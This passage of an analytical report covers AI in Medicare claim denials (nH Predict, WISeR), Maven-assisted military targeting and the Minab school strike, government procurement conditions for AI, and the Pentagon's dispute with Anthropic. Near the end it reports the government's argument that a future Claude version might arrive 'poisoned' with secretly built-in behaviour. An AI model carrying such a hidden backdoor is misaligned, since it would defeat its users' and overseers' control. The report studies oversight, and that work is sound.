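If every reversal corrected an error, the lawsuit's figures imply that between 180 and 99,980 of every 100,000 denials were wrongful, or at least 0.18%. The range is this wide because nobody has checked the 99,800 denials that patients did not appeal. Those denials may contain proportionally fewer errors if patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but the frailest patients may have strong cases and be too weak to pursue them. The inspector general's figures raise the minimum to about 17%, which is already serious, though they come from a step at which UnitedHealth says it no longer used nH Predict.

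Some reversals may not correct an error. KFF suggests that insurers may reverse a denial to keep the case from going to an independent reviewer, since losing there would lower the plan's public quality rating. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the nursing-facility denials that patients appealed. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, says the inspector general ignored the reasons for denials, such as missing documents. But a patient with incomplete paperwork still has to wait. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average.

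nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need and does not issue denials, so none of these numbers is its error rate. To measure its accuracy, a tester would need to compare its estimates with how long patients needed care. Records of past stays are a poor guide to this if insurers cut some of those stays short.

### Rules that are hard to enforce

Since January 2024, Medicare's rules have required private plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told insurers that they may use software to help predict the length of a stay but cannot end coverage because of the prediction alone. This rule directly addresses the use of an average as a limit.

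CMS has little information to help it enforce it. It does not yet require insurers to report denials for each type of service, though it began a pilot in 2026 and expects to require the data from 2027. KFF expects the results to take several more years. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, published in June 2026, recommended that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including which contractor handled it. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, which the inspector general still lists as unimplemented.

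Patients cannot easily enforce the rule either. They can appeal, but a successful appeal restores one person's coverage and does not change how the insurer uses its software. In the UnitedHealth case, some claims survived because they rest on the company's own plan documents rather than on Medicare's rules. An insurer that promised less in its documents might have faced no claim.

Several states have tried to require a clinician to make the decision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a physician or another qualified health professional deny care as medically unnecessary, and requires AI tools to take account of the individual patient's record. Humanoid Liability's *AI Healthcare Claim Denial Litigation*, a page on an anonymous website, counts 19 states considering laws after California's. State regulators can apply such laws to the insurers they supervise, but the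 Medicare Act overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. State laws would therefore give little protection to the patients in the nH Predict case.

A law of this kind would also make little difference to an insurer whose physicians already sign every denial, as UnitedHealth says its physicians do. A regulator cannot tell from a signature how long the physician spent on the patient's records. To find out, the regulator would need the computer logs, and probably the targets that managers had set.

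Audits are more promising because they can reach the denials that nobody appealed. An auditor could pick 400 of the 82,000 in the table at random and have independent physicians review them. If the physicians found 80 wrong, the error rate would be about 20%, give or take four percentage points, or roughly 16,400 patients. The Senate investigation recommended a more limited version, in which CMS would audit insurers after a sharp rise in denials, according to AJMC's *Insurers’ AI Denials of Postacute Care Face Senate Scrutiny*. It also recommended rules to limit how far predictive tools influence human decisions. Two senators were still asking the three insurers for records in 2026, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*.

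### WISeR, a programme that pays for savings

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, has seldom required prior authorisation. On 1 January 2026 CMS began to require it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington for a group of procedures that includes steroid injections in the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. The programme, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, runs until the end of 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of prior authorisation in traditional Medicare's history.

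There is a reasonable case for some checking. In its invitation to contractors, CMS cites an estimate that waste accounts for 25% of health spending. Traditional Medicare also pays for each service, which rewards doctors for doing more. In *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, Yaver (2026) opposes the programme but acknowledges this incentive when setting out the argument for it.

Six technology companies review the requests, and CMS invited them to use AI. They receive a percentage of the savings. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that CMS calculates their pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". By contrast, CMS reimburses the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims for the cost of their reviews.

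CMS added safeguards. A human clinician must review every denial, a contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and poor scores on quality measures reduce its pay. The second safeguard is weak if few patients appeal. Suppose a contractor's share is 10% and a procedure costs $2,000. The contractor earns nothing for an approval and $200 for a denial that stands. If patients appealed 18% of wrongful denials and won 95% of those appeals, as in the nursing-facility data, the contractor would still earn an average of $166 per wrongful denial, before any quality adjustment.

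The launch went badly. In February CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the limit for an initial decision was three days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters, and the Ohio contractor's online portal missed even an extended deadline. CMS also questioned patterns of denials at Virtix Health in Washington. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog, while Zyter blamed a rushed start and said its clinical reviews had not suffered. Apart from the denial patterns, these were mostly administrative failures that no test of an AI model would have predicted.

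The public knows about the letters because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for them. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages as evidence of widespread delays and denials, with reports of patient harm. Doctors and patients interviewed for *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) called the trial "horrendous". In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that had once taken about two weeks to complete. However, Hanson points out that CMS's letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) calls for stronger legal limits on governments'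 use of automated decisions.

The programme has reduced the number of procedures. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises an October study in JAMA by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% in the six states relative to other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Services outside the programme did not change significantly. The data include patients who are not on Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger. But the study counted procedures and did not assess who needed them, so patients who never needed an injection, gave up on getting one or were still waiting for a decision in June would all lower the count equally.

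CMS is both the regulator and the buyer, and its power as a buyer has been useful. It demanded explanations within weeks of the launch and threatened to withhold payment from the Ohio contractor. By contrast, it still lacks basic data on denials by private Medicare plans. But CMS also chose to pay contractors for savings, so it would have to judge whether its own payment method causes wrongful denials. It could instead give contractors no reason to favour approval or denial by paying a fixed fee for each review and deducting money for errors that an independent auditor finds in a random sample of both.

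Congress has not decided whether WISeR should continue. In May GAO found that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. A House committee voted in June to bar federal money for it, but that bill stalled, and in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps the programme running expires on 11 December.

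## AI in military targeting

When an officer approves an air strike or an insurer's physician signs a denial, software has helped to prepare the case, and the signature does not show how carefully anyone checked it. The US military relied heavily on such software in the war that the US and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of a system called Maven. One strike that day hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children.

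### What Maven does

Project Maven started in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to use AI to find objects in drone video. Its present version, the Maven Smart System, is a much broader product made by Palantir. *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* (Bivens) discusses a demonstration in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer switches several data feeds on and off on a single screen. These feeds include satellite images, radar and reports from human sources, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

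Maven can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and propose a weapon and the fuel needed for an attack. A person then approves or rejects the target. Albergotti reports that planning that once took hours or days now takes minutes. The step after approval can be even faster. Palantir representatives told Rozouvan that once a person approves a target, the software can connect the sensor that found it to the weapon that will hit it (*Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*).

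Maven uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, which scans and summarises documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. An earlier Wall Street Journal report, quoted by Olson (2026) in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, listed "target identification" among Claude's uses. The two descriptions may refer to the same task, since a point of interest can become a target once an analyst agrees. Hours before the war, President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude during a contract dispute with Anthropic, but removing it would take months. According to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*, a government legal brief later revealed that Maven also uses Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

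Maven's image recognition, a separate component, correctly identifies objects about 60% of the time, according to Defense Department data cited by Air Force Times. That would be a serious weakness in a search for camouflaged missile launchers, but it has little to do with Minab, where the building was in plain sight and the military misunderstood what it was for.

### What went wrong at Minab

The school stood beside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis of satellite images carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Google Earth images show a play area from 2017. For about nine years, therefore, anyone who compared old and new images could have seen that part of the site had changed.

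A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been struck. An officer from outside Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, submitted a report on the strike in April. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings, so accounts of the cause come mostly from unnamed officials.

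In March, Albergotti's sources rejected the AI explanation and blamed the people who had built the target list over decades. They said the compound was a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance from intelligence and satellite images. Central Command maintains the list, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers normally recheck each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for software to compare images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison. The sources argued that AI would probably have avoided the error, since even an internet search could have found the school.

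Reports in the summer put more of the blame on commanders. Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings were part of the platform staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

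The military, whose systems were not connected to one another, also missed an analyst's note that the site was a school, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

The case against the software became stronger in the autumn. Pentagon investigators found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting had contributed to the strike, along with outdated intelligence and stale satellite images, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In October, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. A chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing the site, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*.

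These accounts may be compatible. If a database wrongly lists a school as part of a base, and Maven ranks targets from that database, then Maven may recommend the school while working as designed. The recommendation can also make an old entry look recently assessed. Palantir could then be right that its software did not malfunction, and investigators could be right that relying on it contributed to the deaths.

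The software's design still matters, because someone chose to let staff dismiss the warnings. Software can block a target from moving forward until a named person has looked at a recent image. Palantir's UK head says militaries decide how to use such tools, according to MyJoyOnline. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm "so they don't get them".

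### How much time the reviewers had

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. This rate would prove that nobody could have checked the targets properly only if one person had reviewed them all in sequence. A hundred reviewers working in parallel around the clock would have 2,400 hours between them, or 2.4 hours per target. With eight-hour shifts, the military would need 300 people to do this.

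Much of the review also takes place before the first day. The compound at Minab had probably been on a list for years, so staff had far more than 2.4 hours to notice the school. But according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, each with its own intelligence to review. The total number of strikes therefore cannot show whether the review was adequate. An investigator would need to know how many people reviewed targets, how long each spent, what they had to check and whether they could stop a strike.

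The check needed at Minab was short. If comparing an old satellite image with a new one and searching for the address online takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours of work, which 21 people could finish in one eight-hour shift. Some checks would raise questions that take much longer to settle, but commanders could have postponed those few targets and struck the rest.

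The pace of strikes can affect the total number of mistakes more than the error rate does. If 1% of strikes hit the wrong target, 1,000 strikes produce ten mistakes. If better software halves the error rate but lets the military carry out three times as many strikes, the number rises to 15. US and Israeli forces had hit 13,000 targets by the end of the first month. Nobody outside the military knows the error rate, but even a low one could have meant many mistakes.

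### What a test of the language model could have found

A state tester could have measured how often Claude's summaries of target files omit conflicting evidence. It could have created 200 fictional files, each containing an old report that calls a building a barracks and a newer one that mentions a playground. If the summaries had left out the playground in 20 cases, the tester would have known that Claude omits such conflicts about 10% of the time. The developer could then have tried to correct this, and the military could have required summaries to give the date of every source.

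The same test would not have revealed that the Pentagon's files on Minab were out of date, because testers have no access to those files before a model is released. A model also cannot summarise an analyst's note stored in a system it is not connected to. If commanders dismissed the warnings, they might have dismissed a better summary too.

Testers would need officers as well as software to measure reliance on a list. They could give 60 officers a list of 50 sites, including three schools mislabelled as military in the file, and show half the officers Maven's ranking. If the officers with the ranking caught fewer schools, or if both groups caught fewer with two minutes per site instead of 20, commanders would learn how much time a proper review takes. The design resembles the Oxford experiment with chatbot users. Only the Pentagon could run this test, because it requires the finished system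 and the people who use it.

Anthropic was already cooperating with the US testing center before the war, but the center's remit does not cover mistakes in American targeting. xAI signed its agreement only in May, more than two months after the strike.

### Who tests and reviews targeting software

The Pentagon has several checks of its own. The table sets out what each might have done about Minab.

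| Check | What it covers | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons with some autonomy | Little, since people chose the target and Maven is not itself a weapon |
| Operational testing | Whether troops can use a system well in realistic conditions | Shown that hurried staff dismiss warnings |
| Legal review of targets | Whether an attack would be lawful | Little, if the file described the school as a base |
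| Civilian protection staff | Risks to schools, hospitals and homes | Found the school and had it removed from the list |
| Damage assessment | What a strike hit and why | Nothing for Minab, but it could prevent a repeat |

The best-known rule, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, and does not normally need this approval.

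Maven does not fit neatly into these categories. The directive's description of semi-autonomous weapons includes pointing out possible targets to an operator and ranking them, which Maven also does. But the directive applies to weapon systems, and software that prepares a list for a commander is usually called decision support. If Palantir's software connects an approved target directly to a weapon, there is a stronger argument for treating the combination as a weapon system. Even then, a person would have selected the target, so the senior review would probably not apply.

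This gap is understandable because the directive was meant to address the risk of a weapon that attacks by itself, so it keeps a person in charge of the choice. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision on Minab, according to EconoTimes. If so, the children died even though the strike met the usual demand for a human in the loop. The person approving a target also needs up-to-date information, time to question it and the authority to say no.

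Operational testing comes closest to examining this. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee realistic trials of major systems, independently of the officials who buy them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46, arguing that it duplicated work elsewhere in the department. The armed services still run their own tests, but the cut left fewer independent people to question the results just as the military was adopting AI much faster.

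Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 went further, promising an "AI-first" military, in the phrase O'Connor quotes, and telling the department to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. It treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than deploying imperfectly aligned models. Thirty days may be enough to check that a model runs securely on a classified network, but it is very little time to recruit officers, run a realistic exercise and fix what goes wrong.

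Congress's defence law for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The law for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to form a team to assess AI models and to produce a common framework for doing so by June 2027. The second requirement is more relevant to Maven because it applies whether or not the software is called a weapon. But a framework for models could still leave out the databases and the people, which were the weak points at Minab.

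Some lawyers review a new weapon before the military adopts it, while others advise on particular targets and depend on the target file. A Revolutionary Guard base is generally a lawful target in a war with Iran and a school in normal use is not, so a wrong label in the file can lead a careful lawyer to the wrong answer. The law does not excuse every such mistake, because attackers must take all feasible precautions to verify what they are hitting. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take those precautions. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

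Staff whose job is to protect civilians would have had a better chance of questioning the label. But the Pentagon had scaled back the office that Congress created to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Nobody knows whether the office, at full strength, would have reviewed the Minab site, which was on a list of more than 1,000.

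### The British rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence has rules better suited to decision support. Its directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), published in November 2024, applies to AI across defence, so it would cover a British version of Maven whether or not anyone called it a weapon. Under the directive, senior officers are responsible for AI in their parts of the ministry, and teams are expected to consider safety, law and ethical risk from a system's planning to its retirement.

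Britain must also review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The US has not joined that protocol, though its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons. A government could reasonably treat software that chooses the order of attack as a new method of warfare, and so review it under Article 36, even if the software does not fire weapons itself.

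JSP 936 is still the ministry's own policy, which it applies to itself, and outsiders rarely see the results. No civilian regulator oversees military AI as the FDA oversees medical devices, and the EU's AI Act excludes military systems, so aligning the British approach with European law would not provide that oversight. The directive might have made someone responsible for the age of Maven's data, but it could not guarantee that a commander in a hurry would listen to that person.

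### The case for speed

Commanders have good reasons to want fast targeting. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (quoted in O'Connor). A crew can fire a missile from a truck and drive away within minutes. If staff take 2.4 hours to approve an attack on the truck, it will be gone, and its next missile may kill people. Speed can also matter against fixed sites on the first day of a war, when surprise keeps the other side from moving equipment or preparing its air defences.

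Striking the compound at Minab was much less urgent because it could not move. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had historically not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency. Files on low-priority targets are more likely to be out of date, so these targets need more checking before a strike. Commanders could set review times by type of target, allowing minutes for a launcher about to fire and requiring a check of recent images for a fixed target such as a building. Albergotti notes that the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, where speed helps most.

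Critics doubt that the pace served the war's aims. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, while Iran kept attacking US forces and shipping. In RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Noah Sylvia of the defence think tank described commanders as under pressure to create targets more quickly.

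AI can also slow down a bad decision. After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software that compares images of every site on a target list could spot walls and playgrounds that tired analysts miss. It would help most if it drew on sources other than the database it is checking, and if staff could not dismiss its warnings as easily as they dismissed earlier ones.

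### What secrecy prevents

Some secrecy is necessary because Iran could use a published target list to decide what to move, and details of how the US gathers intelligence could expose sources. These reasons don't apply to everything about a strike that is already over. About two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account of what happened and what the Pentagon was doing to prevent a repeat, according to CNN's Cohen. In June, senators sought to withhold Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon submitted its report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Lawmakers were still demanding the findings in mid-July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

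The restrictions also kept information from people inside the military. After a notable strike, analysts normally carry out a three-stage damage assessment. They finished the first two stages within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources said Central Command had also "locked down" interviews that could have helped officers who were still launching strikes on Iran. A US official, however, said the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and took longer because the failures went back years. Even so, the military could have warned its other targeting teams about the database without deciding who was to blame.

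The military may not even record what its software contributed. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson, asked about an earlier strike that had killed a civilian, said the military had "no way of knowing" whether AI was involved. Without such records, the Pentagon cannot compare the error rates of strikes with and without Maven, so it cannot test the claim that AI makes targeting more careful. Each strike file could record whether Maven proposed the target, how old the newest image was, and who dismissed any warning. The files could remain classified but be available to the department's inspector general and the congressional committees that oversee it.

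## Conditions that governments set when they buy AI

The Pentagon pays for Maven, so it could have used the contract to require the software to record who dismisses a warning, without an act of Congress. Any public body that buys AI can refuse to sign until the supplier provides evidence that the product works. The contract can also let the buyer test the product and require the supplier to report incidents within days and give advance notice of updates. If the supplier breaks these terms, the buyer can withhold payment or stop using the product, as Medicare's administrators threatened to do with a WISeR contractor.

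A purchasing condition applies only to companies that want the contract, whereas a bank supervisor's rule applies to every bank it supervises. A vendor that dislikes one hospital's terms can sell to another. The buyer's leverage therefore depends on how badly the supplier needs the sale and how easily the buyer could go elsewhere. A buyer also has its own priorities, such as price, speed or freedom of action, and can use the same leverage to have a safeguard removed.

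### Rules for US civilian agencies

On 3 April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on how federal agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. The White House (2025) presented them as a way to speed up adoption and quoted an official who blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow progress.

M-25-21 nevertheless contains safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which broadly means systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to meet these requirements or stop using the systems that did not. If a vendor will not let an agency inspect its model, the agency can still test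 it by asking it questions and examining the answers.

These rules address many of the harms that CAISI's agreements with developers leave out, because the agency buying a system has to test it for its intended use. But the agency also decides which of its systems count as high-impact, and it can waive the requirements. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, it must report waivers to OMB and disclose them publicly. Disclosure helps outsiders question a waiver, but the agency doesn't need a waiver for a system it never classified as high-impact.

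Each agency's chief AI officer has a leading role in these decisions. According to a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, these officers are meant to be "change agents and AI advocates", and that role gives them a reason to interpret "high-impact" narrowly.

The purchasing memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), tells agencies to buy "effective and trustworthy" AI in a timely and cost-effective way. According to Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy*, agencies must involve staff from several fields when they plan a purchase, including law, IT, privacy and civil liberties. A privacy lawyer may notice that a tool sends case files to the vendor, and an engineer may notice that the data can't be exported if the agency changes supplier. Neither memorandum covers national security systems,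 so they would not have applied to Maven.

### A standard contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can use, so a single GSA clause can affect purchases across the government. In March 2026, GSA released the first draft of such a clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Contracting officers would have had to include it in every contract for AI capabilities.

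That draft would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. GSA dropped this provision in June, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The narrower June version dealt mainly with how contractors protect data when they supply large language models to the government or use them in government work.

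It also gave contractors several protections, including two that limit agencies. Contractors did not have to reveal trade secrets in their documentation, so an agency might never learn how a model had been trained or adjusted. An agency also had to give a contractor written notice and time to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause. This is fair to a contractor that has made an honest mistake, but the agency needs to be able to switch off a harmful tool in the meantime. Federal contracts usually also let the government end them for its own convenience, though it may then have to pay for work already done.

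Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued the clause at the start of October as a "deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, gives 19 October as the effective date and notes that GSA had made some of the changes industry groups wanted. Some commenters on earlier drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

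A contract clause about data protects an agency's files, but it does little for a person whose benefit claim a model has summarised badly. Agencies have to test the tool on their own work to protect people from such errors.

### A state tester gets closer to the users

GSA also runs USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try generative AI tools and review their security and performance before adopting them. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to Bordoloi (2026).

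On 18 March GSA and CAISSI, then called CAISI, agreed to work together on evaluating AI for federal buyers. NIST (2026) announced that they would produce guidelines for testing AI before deployment and tools for agencies to measure its performance afterwards. According to GSA, CAISSI would help it evaluate advanced models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and run hands-on tests "within real federal workflows".

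This gives CAISSI access to the people who use a model and to the work they do with it, which its agreements with developers do not provide. Suppose an agency wants a tool that summarises disability claims for its caseworkers. It could run the tool on 500 old claims and find that 15 summaries, or 3%, leave out an important medical report. The agency might accept that rate if caseworkers still read the full file. Six months later the vendor updates the model, and the same test finds 40 omissions, or 8%. The agency can now demand a fix or go back to staff-written summaries. CAISSI could not have found either figure by testing the model before release, because it would not have had the claims.

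A poor result on USAi also has more direct consequences than a private report to a developer, because a customer sees it and can refuse to buy. That may give a vendor a stronger reason to lower its model's omission rate.

Under the agreement, CAISSI mainly supplies methods, so the agencies still need staff who can assemble the 500 claims and judge the summaries. CAISSI also has a small budget and national security work to do, and could give only modest help to more than 40 agencies. A state government or hospital that buys the same tool would benefit only if the federal buyers published what they found.

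### Note-taking tools in the NHS

The National Health Service (NHS) in England faces the same problem with far more buyers. Many hospitals and general practices have started using "ambient scribes", also called ambient voice technology. The software transcribes a consultation and drafts a note or letter for the clinician to check. It saves typing, but a draft can leave out an allergy or include a symptom the patient never mentioned. If the clinician misses the error, it enters the medical record, where the next doctor may rely on it.

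NHS England, which oversees the health service, published guidance in April 2025 on AI tools that transcribe or summarise speech. It distinguishes software that only transcribes, which a clinician can check fairly easily, from software that uses generative AI to summarise. A summarising product is likely to count as a medical device and needs at least Class I registration with the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA. The guidance also refers buyers to existing NHS standards for clinical safety, data protection and cybersecurity.

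In June 2025 NHS England's national chief clinical information officer warned NHS organisations that products that did not meet these standards were already in wide use. Some suppliers were approaching hospitals and practices directly. A condition can be weak when thousands of buyers apply it separately. For example, a doctor could start using an AI scribe on a phone before anyone in the organisation had read the guidance.

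In early 2026 NHS England set up a national registry of suppliers that certify they meet its requirements. Practice managers can now start with the registry instead of a sales call, but suppliers join it largely by making their own declarations, and buyers still have to do their own checks. The table shows who vouches for the main pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Who produces or checks it |
|---|---|
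| Clinical safety file for the product | The supplier, using its own clinical safety officer |
| Class I device status | The supplier declares that the product complies, and the MHRA registers it without assessing it first |
| NHS digital technology questionnaire | The supplier fills it in, and the buyer reviews the answers |
| Penetration test, an attempt to break into the product | An outside security tester |
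| Safety assessment of local use | The hospital or practice |
| Data protection assessment | The hospital or practice |

Of these, only the penetration test routinely puts the product in front of an independent tester, who checks whether hackers could break in. Nobody outside the company has to measure how often the notes are wrong.

Self-declaration has some value because a supplier that signs a false statement risks losing its contracts and may face legal action, and a small company can get started without paying for a long review. It works reasonably well for facts that are easy to verify, such as whether a company has appointed a safety officer, but badly for error rates, because the supplier itself may not know the rate in a noisy clinic or for a patient with a strong accent.

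Individual practices can't easily fill this gap. If a scribe leaves out an important fact in one consultation in 200, a practice that carefully checks 50 notes has only a 22% chance of seeing such an omission. If 100 practices each checked 50 notes and sent in the results, NHS England would have 5,000 notes and could expect about 25 omissions. It could then compare products, or notice if one got worse after an update. The registry would be a natural place to publish those figures, and NHS England could make reporting them a condition of staying on it.

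### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon used its purchasing power to remove restrictions set by Anthropic, a supplier it had been satisfied with until then. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

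Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. However, Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

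Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

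The dispute spread to agencies that had no part in it. GSA suspended Claude on USAi the same day, acting on the president's order rather than a test result. Less than three weeks later, it announced its partnership with CAISI on better evaluation. Offices in the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also removed Anthropic's products. One FDA contractor replaced Claude with a competing model.

### Two courts, two answers

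Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked the government's actions while the case there continued. In April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the separate exclusion. It weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The final rulings also differed.

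| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law the government used | Section 3252, on supply-chain risks to sensitive defence systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
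| Chance to respond | Inadequate | Prompt notice and a fair opportunity |

Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do this. The Pentagon first warned that the company might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation, but Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government then argued that a future version might arrive "poisoned", with unwanted behaviour that Anthropic had secretly built in.

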